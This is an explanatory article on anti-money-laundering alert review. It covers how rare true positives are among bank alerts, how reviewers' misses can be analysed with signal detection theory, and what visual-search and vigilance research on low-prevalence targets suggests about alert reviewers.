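# Rare true positives and missed cases in anti-money-laundering alert review

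## What does an alert reviewer decide, and how rare are true positives?

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. Banks in most countries are legally required to monitor their customers' transactions for it and report what they find suspicious. This duty is much the same across countries because it is based on recommendations by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries created in 1989. A large bank handles too many payments for people to inspect each one, so software screens them first and raises an alert when a customer's transactions match a rule or score above a threshold. A reviewer, who is a bank employee or contractor, then either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for fuller investigation.

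Reviewers close most alerts, usually correctly, because most alerts concern innocent customers. The worry is that they may also close the few that should go further (true positives). Each true positive may sit among dozens of alerts that should be closed, and visual search studies have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Whether this happens at a bank depends on what a reviewer decides and how rare true positives are. Banks and regulators have described the decision in some detail, but nobody has directly measured the share of alerts that are true positives.

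### From rule to report

Most monitoring systems still run on rules. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a SWIFT Institute working paper based on 63 interviews and a review of industry documents, lists the usual patterns these rules flag: heavy use of cash, money that travels in a circle, dormant accounts that suddenly become busy, and payments to high-risk countries. The software typically checks transactions in daily, weekly or monthly batches, after the money has moved.

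US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid that report, an offense called structuring. Banks therefore often filter for cash deposits just under the limit, say between $7,000 and $10,000. In an invented but ordinary case, a customer deposits $9,200, $8,700 and $9,500 over two weeks, and the filter raises an alert. The reviewer checks the deposits, the profile the bank drew up when it took the customer on, and any earlier alerts. If the customer runs a busy restaurant whose takings have looked like this for years, the reviewer closes the alert. If the profile describes a salaried office worker with no side business, the reviewer escalates it. The decision is harder if the customer runs a restaurant but its cash deposits doubled in the spring for no obvious reason.

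The legal test behind the decision is suspicion. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, stated in answers issued jointly with the banking regulators in October 2025 that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report anything. The obligation arises only if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rule. The FFIEC, the joint council of US federal bank regulators, sets a test for unusual transactions more generally in its examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The test is whether the bank knows of a reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. An inheritance or a house sale will often supply one.

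In the largest banks, an alert can pass through three levels of review. According to Redhead, Level 1 removes obvious false positives, Level 2 checks whether there are real grounds for concern, and Level 3 is a fuller investigation that can end in a recommendation to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national authorities. Level 1 and 2 staff work mainly from the bank's own customer records and the internet, while Level 3 investigators, many of them with police, military or intelligence experience, usually also have other data sources and analytical software. Reviewers therefore have the least information when they first decide whether to close an alert, which is also when a true positive can most easily be missed. In a survey of mainly European bank operations by the consultancy EY (2018), 67 percent of investigators did initial review and 22 percent did the more detailed second-level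 work.

A decision to dismiss an alert is also usually final. In a process diagram from the consultancy PwC (2019), an alert that the reviewer judges not suspicious becomes a false positive, and nobody works on it further.

### What a closure leaves on record

In the United States, a reviewer who decides against filing a SAR may leave no written justification that someone could check later. FinCEN stated in its October 2025 answers that banks have no duty to document such a decision and that regulators do not expect them to. Many banks had assumed a stricter requirement, but FinCEN had encouraged these records since 2006 without requiring them. If a bank does keep one, "a short, concise statement" will suffice in most cases, with more for complicated investigations.

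This changed practice, if not the law. Under the older text of the examiners' manual, which is still in place, banks should document the specific reason for filing or not filing. Under a 2024 copy of the FFIEC procedures, examiners check that the bank has procedures for recording decisions not to file. A banner on the manual now directs examiners to the October 2025 answers instead. The motive was to reduce the burden of documentation. *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, a legal note on Mondaq, quotes a Treasury undersecretary acknowledging the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

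The answers concern the decision not to file, which in a big bank comes at the end of the review chain. A Level 1 closure comes at the start and follows the bank's own procedures, and many banks may still require a paragraph of reasons. Other countries also have their own rules. Still, a one-line closure records what the reviewer concluded and very little about what the reviewer looked at, so anyone searching old closures for missed cases has less information to work with.

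Supervisors also put little weight on a single wrongly closed alert. Under the manual, examiners should not criticize a bank that followed its procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure to file is significant or shows bad faith. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April 2026 that would similarly focus supervision and enforcement on significant or systematic failures in a bank's program.

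### How many alerts deserve escalation?

The share of true positives among the alerts is their prevalence. Banks more often quote its complement, the share of alerts that turn out harmless, and call it the false-positive rate. Redhead puts this share at about 70 to 95 percent and the share of alerts that end in a SAR at 2 to 10 percent. The ranges do not add up to 100 percent because some alerts look odd enough to investigate but turn out to have an explanation.

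A first-level reviewer who escalates an alert from that middle group has done the right thing even if no SAR follows, so the SAR share understates how many alerts the reviewer should pass on. EY's survey allows a rough separation of these alerts from those that led to a SAR. In retail banking, 14 percent of alerts led to a SAR and about another 9 percent were worth investigating. The corresponding figures were 6 and 10 percent in corporate banking, 1 and 14 percent in wealth management, and 0.2 and 6 percent in the markets business, which trades securities. By this estimate, nearly a quarter of retail alerts deserved more than a first look, compared with about one in sixteen in markets. A single prevalence figure for all anti-money-laundering alerts hides these differences between business lines.

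US figures fall within Redhead's range. Nineteen large US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the banks' lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. That is about 4 SARs per 100 alerts, but this isn't strictly the share of alerts that led to a SAR, because some SARs begin with a tip from branch staff and one SAR may cover several alerts.

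The familiar figure of "over 90 percent" comes largely from consultancies, and from vendors who repeat them. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's site, gives 90 to 95 percent and credits a PwC report. Redhead's own range draws on published figures from EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey. The PwC item dates from September 2010, so it may well be the report Furst had in mind. In a later document on compliance costs, PwC puts the average at 90 to 99 percent. Leffer and Sommerer (2024), in *AI Generated Money Laundering Alerts as Probable Cause in Criminal Law?*, cite a false-positive rate of "up to 99%", but they are counting SARs that did not suffice for an indictment, not alerts. Bank staff had already escalated and reported those cases.

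Firms that sell better monitoring benefit from a high estimate of false positives, so the figure calls for care, though not dismissal. Redhead's interviewees, who included many compliance officers, most often put the false-positive rate of conventional systems at 80 to 90 percent and thought it had hardly changed in decades. Two of them had seen conventional systems in which 20 to 30 percent of alerts became SARs. True positives are probably a minority of alerts almost everywhere, often a small one, and the claim that over 90 percent of alerts are harmless probably holds for many queues but not all.

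The alert queue at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, is far from that figure. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's search for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on. Under the old rules, analysts confirmed 61 percent of the alerts they reviewed. The bank then introduced a machine-learning model that uses 280 features of each customer, such as the ratio of money in to money out over different periods. The analysts have time for only about 100 investigations a week, although the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases in that time. Analysts confirmed 89 percent of the model's alerts, and the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. Multiplying these figures gives about 129 confirmed cases a month under the old rules and about 269 with the model.

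The result comes from one bank, one month and a team of three analysts, and "confirmed" means that an analyst agreed with the alert. The analysts could also see a machine-written explanation of why the customer looked risky, so their agreement was not independent of the system they were checking. Mule accounts are also a relatively easy target. Other laundering seldom produces outside evidence (one European specialist told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card"), but mule accounts produce some, because fraud victims complain and police seize funds. Part of the model's training data came from police seizure orders.

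The threshold OCBC chose produced few false alerts, but roughly one in five known mule cases scored too low to raise an alert. The test also covered only cases that someone had already reviewed.

A bank partly determines the prevalence of true positives among its alerts when it sets its alert criteria. It can use broad criteria, which catch more laundering but flag far more innocent activity, or narrow criteria, which miss more laundering. OCBC set its threshold with its analysts' capacity in mind. US banks have less freedom to do so. The FFIEC procedures warn that alert volume "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", and US authorities have fined banks for capping alerts. An AI agent that closes some alerts before human review would also change the prevalence among those that remain.

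### Hits, misses and false alarms

To illustrate reviewers' errors, suppose that 5 of 100 alerts are true positives. A reviewer, who doesn't know which alerts are true positives, handles the same 100 as follows.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4 (hits) | 1 (miss) | 5 |
| Harmless alerts | 19 (false alarms) | 76 (correct closures) | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

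The numbers are made up, but 77 closures in 100 alerts is realistic, since in EY's survey between 69 and 85 percent of alerts went no further than initial triage. A hit is a true positive that the reviewer escalates, and a miss is one that the reviewer closes. The hit rate here is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is 20 percent. A false alarm is a harmless alert that the reviewer escalates. The false-alarm rate is the share of *harmless* alerts that are escalated, here 19 out of 95, or 20 percent.

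The false-positive share in the same table is 95 percent. This figure describes the mix of alerts that the software sends before anyone has looked at them, so it doesn't measure how well reviewers do their work. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that a reviewer escalates. A reviewer who escalated everything would have a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, and one who closed everything would have a rate of zero, but the queue would be 95 percent harmless in both cases. The reviewer who closed everything would also be right 95 percent of the time while missing every true positive, so accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare.

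Two further quantities separate a reviewer's skill from a reviewer's caution. Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Harmless files mostly leave a weak impression and true positives a stronger one, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer escalates. On the usual assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, one can compute the two from the rates in the table:

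d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of 1.68 and a criterion c of 0, which means the reviewer leans neither toward escalating nor against it. A positive c means the reviewer demands more evidence before escalating.

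Suppose a second reviewer has the same d′ but a c of about 0.59. This reviewer catches 3 of the 5 true positives and escalates only about 7 of the 95 harmless alerts. That is twice as many misses and less than half as many false alarms as the first reviewer, although both are equally able to tell the two kinds of file apart. Better data and training are the remedy for reviewers who cannot tell them apart, but not for those who can and have come to require too much evidence before escalating.

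A bank's own statistics would barely show the change. Suppose that later investigators clear all the false alarms and report every hit. The bank then files 4 SARs and records 96 false positives with the first reviewer, compared with 3 and 97 with the second. Misses are counted as false positives because Redhead defines the industry's false-positive rate as the share of alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. Doubling the misses would therefore raise the recorded rate only from 96% to 97%, which would look like a slightly noisier monitoring system.

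### Why nobody can fill in the table

A SAR records a bank's judgment, since no bank has the all-knowing person who produced the first column of the table. The FFIEC manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Banks also have reason to err on the side of filing. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, describes "defensive" reports, which a bank files to protect itself from its regulator when staff cannot fully verify that a flagged transaction was legitimate. It also describes a threshold for filing that has fallen over time. Some alerts that end in a SAR must therefore be harmless.

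The authorities' later decisions don't show how many reports were well founded either. Leffer and Sommerer write that banks and other firms in Germany submitted about 340,000 reports in a year. The national financial intelligence unit passed about 52,000 of them to prosecutors, and about 1,100 led to a judgment or an indictment. That is 0.3 percent of the reports (their text has 0.5). The other 99.7 percent were not necessarily unfounded, since prosecutors lack time and evidence, and a report can be useful years later in a different case. Among the US banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to one. This figure also measures law enforcement's interest rather than guilt.

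There are few official figures on how useful the reports are. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has called for a consistent method of tracking the results of efforts against illicit finance. FinCEN has advertised an effectiveness figure of more than 90 percent, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank hostile to the reporting regime, pointed out that this is the share of surveyed law-enforcement officials who said they value the data. Banks also lack good figures. In a Thomson Reuters survey reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade site, 71 percent of participants did not know how many of their reports were false positives, and 78 percent did not know how many were false negatives.

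Identifying mistaken closures is difficult conceptually as well as practically, because a reviewer's duty is to escalate what is suspicious on the available facts, whether or not the customer is a launderer. A reviewer should escalate an honest customer's inexplicable pattern of deposits, but has no grounds to escalate a launderer whose file looks impeccable. Criminals can make their file at each bank look impeccable by spreading their transactions over several banks. Even with a complete list of launderers, someone would have to check what each reviewer could have seen to determine which closures were mistakes.

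Hardly anyone systematically checks for missed cases. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks look for them among SARs that did not start with an alert, such as those prompted by a referral from front-line staff. It also notes that the usual test for false negatives is to lower an existing threshold slightly and inspect the additional alerts. Both methods find cases for which the software raised no alert, but not cases in which a reviewer wrongly closed one. Quality checkers can reopen closed alerts, but they made up only 4 percent of investigators in EY's survey, and a second reader of the same limited file can establish only whether the two reviewers agree.

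## Why do people miss targets that rarely appear?

Psychologists can count how many targets people miss because they plant the targets themselves, whereas banks can't count their wrongly closed alerts. In these experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The participants looked at pictures, X-rays or scans, while alert reviewers read account records, so the reasons behind the effect matter more to banks than the exact miss rates.

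### The basic finding

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) started this line of research with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Untrained volunteers looked at displays of overlapping objects and reported whether each display contained a tool. They could take as long as they liked, and the computer told them after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. False alarms became less common as tools became rarer.

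Such experiments require many searches, since 2,000 displays at 1 percent prevalence contain only 20 targets, but researchers have repeated the result many times. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, a conference abstract, describes a version with simulated baggage X-rays in which searchers missed 18 percent of the guns and knives at 50 percent prevalence and 40 percent at 1 percent prevalence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that other untrained searchers have missed 40 percent or more at prevalences of 10 percent or below.

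*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1 and 30 percent, with one of about 50 percent. At low prevalence the criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large difference for psychology, while d′ did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true average may be smaller, because the most extreme results tended to come from small studies, which can happen when journals favor striking findings. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, and Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a stricter criterion too.

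The shift grew as the gap in prevalence widened. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few used one above 10 percent. Most of the laboratory evidence therefore concerns targets rarer than the alerts worth investigating in EY's survey, especially those in retail banking. If the effect occurs in alert review at all, it should be milder in retail queues.

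### What goes wrong in a missed search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner thought people stop looking too soon. After a long run of displays without a target, searchers answer "absent" faster and faster, until they spend less time on a display than it usually takes to find a target. Eye tracking supports this explanation, as searchers look at fewer of the objects in each picture when targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research.

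The baggage experiment also tested whether slowing people down would reduce the misses. Searchers got a warning, called a speeding ticket, whenever they answered "absent" too fast. They slowed down by about 0.7 seconds but still missed 40 percent of the targets at 2 percent prevalence, which suggests that haste is not the only cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave two reasons to be cautious about this result. Watching one's own speed is a second task that may distract from the search, and a searcher can avoid a ticket by waiting before starting to look, without looking for any longer.

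Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, devised a better test of whether people err because they rush the answer they give most often. They raised prevalence to 98 percent in a simulated baggage search, so people who rushed their usual answer would now rush "present". People raised more false alarms but answered "present" no faster than before. They took much longer to answer "absent", which was now the rare answer. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not.

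Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes how much evidence a searcher needs before accepting an object as a target and how long the searcher continues before giving up. Peltier and Becker (2016) explained that these two changes lead to different mistakes. Searchers who give up early miss the target because they never look at it, while those who demand more evidence look at it but dismiss it.

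There is evidence that people miss rare targets both by giving up early and by demanding more evidence before deciding that a target is present. They look at fewer objects, and they also fail to recognize rare targets that they look at directly. *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* (Collins and Schmidt, 2026) starts from this earlier finding. In alert review, giving up early might mean closing a file without opening the customer's earlier alerts. Demanding more evidence might mean reading those alerts and deciding that they aren't strong enough evidence.

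Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler mistake, in which people press "absent" out of habit and notice the target just afterwards. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for tools, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. The group without the key missed 10 percent of the tools at 50 percent prevalence, 19 percent at 10 percent and 31 percent at 2 percent. The group with the key missed 4, 10 and 10 percent at the same prevalences, and used the key almost only to correct misses. People without the key still slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests that they often noticed it.

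Fleck and Mitroff's data don't fully support their conclusion that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct themselves. Before corrections, the group with the key missed 8, 19 and 27 percent of targets as prevalence fell. Corrections reduced this 19-point rise by about two thirds, to 6 points. The remaining rise was not statistically significant, but an experiment with ten people who each saw 20 rare tools could easily fail to detect a real difference.

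The tools in this experiment were also easy to recognize because they lay on a white background and didn't overlap with anything. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, let people correct their answers in a search of simulated baggage X-rays. The low-prevalence effect persisted, which makes sense because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. For example, someone who mistakes a gun in a cluttered bag for a hairdryer wouldn't know to change their answer.

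Measuring d′ and the criterion can't settle the dispute, because both describe people's answers and not how they reached them. For Fleck and Mitroff's group without the key, the average rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence and a criterion, c, that rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. This looks just like people demanding more evidence, although on Fleck and Mitroff's account many of them had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key. Early stopping can look similar, since someone who inspects fewer objects finds fewer targets and mistakes fewer harmless objects for targets. The large criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found is therefore compatible with many mixtures of the three explanations.

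All three explanations are probably right to some extent, and their relative importance depends on the task. Slips of the finger matter most when people answer every few seconds, as they did in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. They should matter much less when a reviewer reads a file before closing it, though that reviewer could still stop reading too soon or demand too much evidence.

### How people learn that targets are rare

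Searchers can adjust to prevalence only if they roughly know what it is. In many experiments, they learn it from feedback after every answer. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger with this feedback than without it. Most of the feedback confirms that an "absent" answer was correct, which reinforces the expectation that the next target will also be absent.

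When targets become rare and people get no feedback, they sometimes become more lenient about what counts as a target. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first half the dots came from the blue end of the range, and later only a tenth did. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who got no feedback began calling more of the purplish dots blue.

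Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say "blue" less often, while people without feedback notice only that they hardly ever say "blue" any more, so they compensate by saying it more. The strictness could also outlast the feedback. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the round with feedback first did not become more lenient in the round without it.

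This reversal is less reliable in search tasks, where withholding feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect. But the effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses still rose to 31 percent in the group that couldn't correct its answers, though they told participants before each set of trials how common the tools would be. A bank reviewer has usually heard that most alerts are harmless, but rarely learns that they were wrong to close a particular one. Experiments with full feedback may therefore overstate the effect in alert review.

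### Professionals miss rare targets too

Trained screeners, like laboratory volunteers, can miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US screeners as part of the final evaluation of their training. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. Threats appeared in 50 percent of the bags in one block and in at most 5 percent in each of the other four. The screeners detected threats better in the 50 percent block, but this block always came fourth and was the only one with full feedback, so practice and feedback may explain part of the improvement.

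*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of mammography, comes much closer to ordinary work. The researchers chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and over nine months slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, so half of the cases they saw there had cancer.

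The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were not extremely hard to detect. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists also flagged 20 percent of healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

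These results count against Fleck and Mitroff's prediction about radiology. Because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, they inferred that the errors of fast, repetitive searching would not explain cancers missed in practice. A large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in 2003 seemed to support them, since it found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But Gur and colleagues measured how well the readers separated diseased from healthy cases overall, which can stay the same while the criterion moves. When they reanalyzed their data in 2008, they found a change in the readers' confidence ratings consistent with a criterion shift.

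The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue, plausibly, that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, but motivation was not the only other difference. The published rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a stricter criterion in the clinic. The radiologists may therefore have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart during ordinary work, which a criterion shift alone would not explain. With only 100 cases, the difference in d′ could also be due to chance.

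Wolfe (2016) suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review that covers the mammography result, that perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening might be due to low prevalence. That estimate assumes that rarity accounts for the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory, so it is better read as an upper limit. The review also reports a similar effect among specialists who read cervical cancer tests. The evidence from professionals makes it hard to attribute the low-prevalence effect merely to boredom among student participants, but the size of the effect in professional work remains uncertain.

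### Rare kinds of target

Targets can be common overall while particular kinds are very rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied this using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for forbidden items. The data covered millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could collect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players found these only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

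Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013) that half of the searches contained a forbidden item, so the players can't have fallen into a habit of always answering "absent". They missed particular items because those items were rare. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency added about the same number of percentage points.

Players may have expected the rare items less, but they also had less practice recognizing them, and the game data don't separate the two explanations. Either would be a problem for a bank, where a reviewer may escalate cash deposits just under the reporting limit every week but see a particular trade-based scheme only once in several years. If the result carries over to alerts, the bank could have a healthy overall escalation rate and still miss most cases of the rare scheme.

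### How strict should a reviewer be?

People are usually right to be skeptical about rare events, although we have so far counted a miss as a failure. Evans and colleagues give the example that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer should probably conclude that they haven't. The same reasoning applies to alerts, and we can work out how skeptical a reviewer should be.

Let p be the prevalence of true positives, so that before anyone opens the file, the odds that an alert is a true positive are p to 1 − p. Suppose the evidence in the file is L times as likely to come from a true positive as from a harmless alert. The reviewer should then multiply the odds by L. Closing the alert risks a miss and escalating it risks a false alarm, so escalation has the lower expected cost when

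L × p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here correct decisions cost nothing. Rearranging gives the smallest value of L at which the reviewer should escalate, which signal detection theory calls β:

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When true positives and harmless alerts are equally common, and missing a true positive is as bad as escalating a harmless alert, β is 1 and the reviewer should escalate whenever the evidence favors a true positive at all. If only 5 percent of alerts are true positives (p = 0.05) and the two errors are still equally bad, β is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reviewer should then escalate only if the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely to come from a true positive as from a harmless alert.

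The miss rate depends on both β and d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the files apart. With the same bell curves as before, c = ln(β)/d′, and the miss rate is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below c − d′/2. If β is 19 and d′ is 2, c is ln(19)/2, or about 1.47, and c − d′/2 is about 0.47. About 68 percent of the curve lies below that point, so the reviewer misses about 68 percent of the true positives. No other criterion would give this reviewer fewer total errors, so the misses aren't due to carelessness or bad training.

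If a miss is instead 19 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of true positives. β then falls to 1 and c to 0, and the same reviewer should miss only about 16 percent of them. The table shows the results of both criteria for 1,000 alerts, along with those of a reviewer who closes every alert.

| Per 1,000 alerts, 50 of them true positives | β = 19 | β = 1 | Close everything |
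|---|---|---|---|
| True positives missed | 34 | 8 | 50 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 6 | 151 | 0 |
| Total errors | 40 | 159 | 50 |
| Total cost in false alarms, if a miss costs as much as 19 of them | about 650 | about 300 | 950 |

The reviewer who minimizes errors makes only about 10 fewer errors than someone who closes every alert without reading it. The reviewer who catches 42 of the 50 true positives makes by far the most errors, but is the best of the three if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

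Harder files widen the gap. At the same prevalence, and if both kinds of error count equally, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 would minimize errors by missing about 30 percent of the true positives, while one with a d′ of 1 would miss about 99 percent. Escalating any files would barely reduce total errors for a reviewer who can hardly tell the two kinds apart. Closing by default can therefore be a sensible response to uninformative files, even though it looks like inattention from outside.

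Real searchers may not follow the formula. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that missing no tools was imperative, but also asked them to keep a good pace. Under the formula, a searcher who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would miss about 20 percent of the tools at 2 percent prevalence, given the d′ of 3.7 implied by their results. The group that couldn't correct its answers missed 31 percent, although greater concern about misses should have brought the rate below 20 percent. This comparison is rough because the volunteers raised too few false alarms for a precise estimate of d′, and because some of the misses were slips, which the formula doesn't account for.

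*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports experiments in which unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Telling reviewers that misses are serious may therefore make them more willing to flag alerts without fully offsetting the effect of true positives being rare.

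There is no agreed figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm in alert review. A false alarm takes some of an investigator's time and may inconvenience an honest customer. A miss may let a drug network keep its account, or it may make no difference because the police would never have read the report. The bank and the public bear different parts of the harm from these errors, so a criterion that suits the bank may be too strict for the public. A reviewer who misses 68 percent of true cases could therefore be using the right criterion, and the miss rate is a fault only if a miss does more harm, relative to a false alarm, than the criterion allows for.

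## Does attention fade during a session of reviewing?

True positives are about equally rare throughout the day, so rarity alone wouldn't make an experienced reviewer miss more of them later on, but time spent reviewing might. People who watch for occasional signals often detect fewer of them the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. But in field studies, mammogram readers and baggage screeners have mostly sped up and flagged fewer items over time, while their detection fell only slightly or not measurably.

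### Rarity and time in a log of closures

A bank that records the time of every decision could check its log for both the low-prevalence effect and a vigilance decrement. Under the low-prevalence effect, reviewers should close a high share of alerts all day, even straight after a break, and that share should change mainly when the mix of alerts changes. With a vigilance decrement, reviewers should close a larger share as they work through more alerts without a break, and a break should at least partly reverse the rise.

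The effects of low prevalence and of time are harder to separate when reviewers are new to a queue. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, note that searchers learn during a session how rare targets are, so low prevalence can itself cause a gradual decline in detection. In a baggage experiment they cite, untrained searchers missed more targets as the session went on when 2 percent of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. A reviewer who has worked on the same queue for months has little left to learn about how rare true positives are, so a decline that starts again each day would suggest an effect of time.

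The order of the alerts can produce a similar trend. If the software puts the riskiest alerts first, closures will become more common later in the day even if the reviewer applies the same standard throughout. Shuffling the alerts removes this problem. The hour of the day may matter separately from the time since the last break. *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues) reports that 1,437 airport screeners had slightly more false alarms on night and early-morning shifts than on ordinary morning shifts, but no significant difference in hits.

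### Mackworth's clock

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea that vigilance declines to a 1944 Royal Air Force report. According to the report, radar operators became worse at detecting submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. The report gave few details of its methods and didn't state how many operators took part.

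The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having air force observers watch a clock for two hours. Its hand moved in steps and occasionally jumped two positions instead of one, and the observers had to report these double jumps. They detected a smaller share of the jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour limits for work that needs constant vigilance. Later experiments found steeper declines when events came quickly, when the signal was hard to distinguish from its background, and when people had to hold a lot in memory.

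These experiments established that detection falls, but not why. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, describes how psychologists began in the early 1960s to ask whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. More recent work adds another possible explanation, lapses, in which a person isn't attending to the task at all. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the detection rate can't separate these explanations. In many standard tasks, people also raise too few false alarms for a reliable estimate of sensitivity (d′) or the criterion.

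To see why false alarms matter, suppose that by late afternoon the reviewer in the first section's example catches only 3 of the 5 true positives.

| Per 100 alerts | True positives caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Total escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Afternoon, closes a quarter of files unread | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Afternoon, lower sensitivity (c still 0) | 3 | 38 | 41 |

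The reviewer misses the same number of true positives in all three afternoons, but the number of escalations differs. The reviewer escalates more files if the only change is that they have become harder to tell apart, and fewer if the reviewer applies a stricter criterion or leaves files unread. A fall in escalations during the day is therefore evidence against lost sensitivity as the sole cause.

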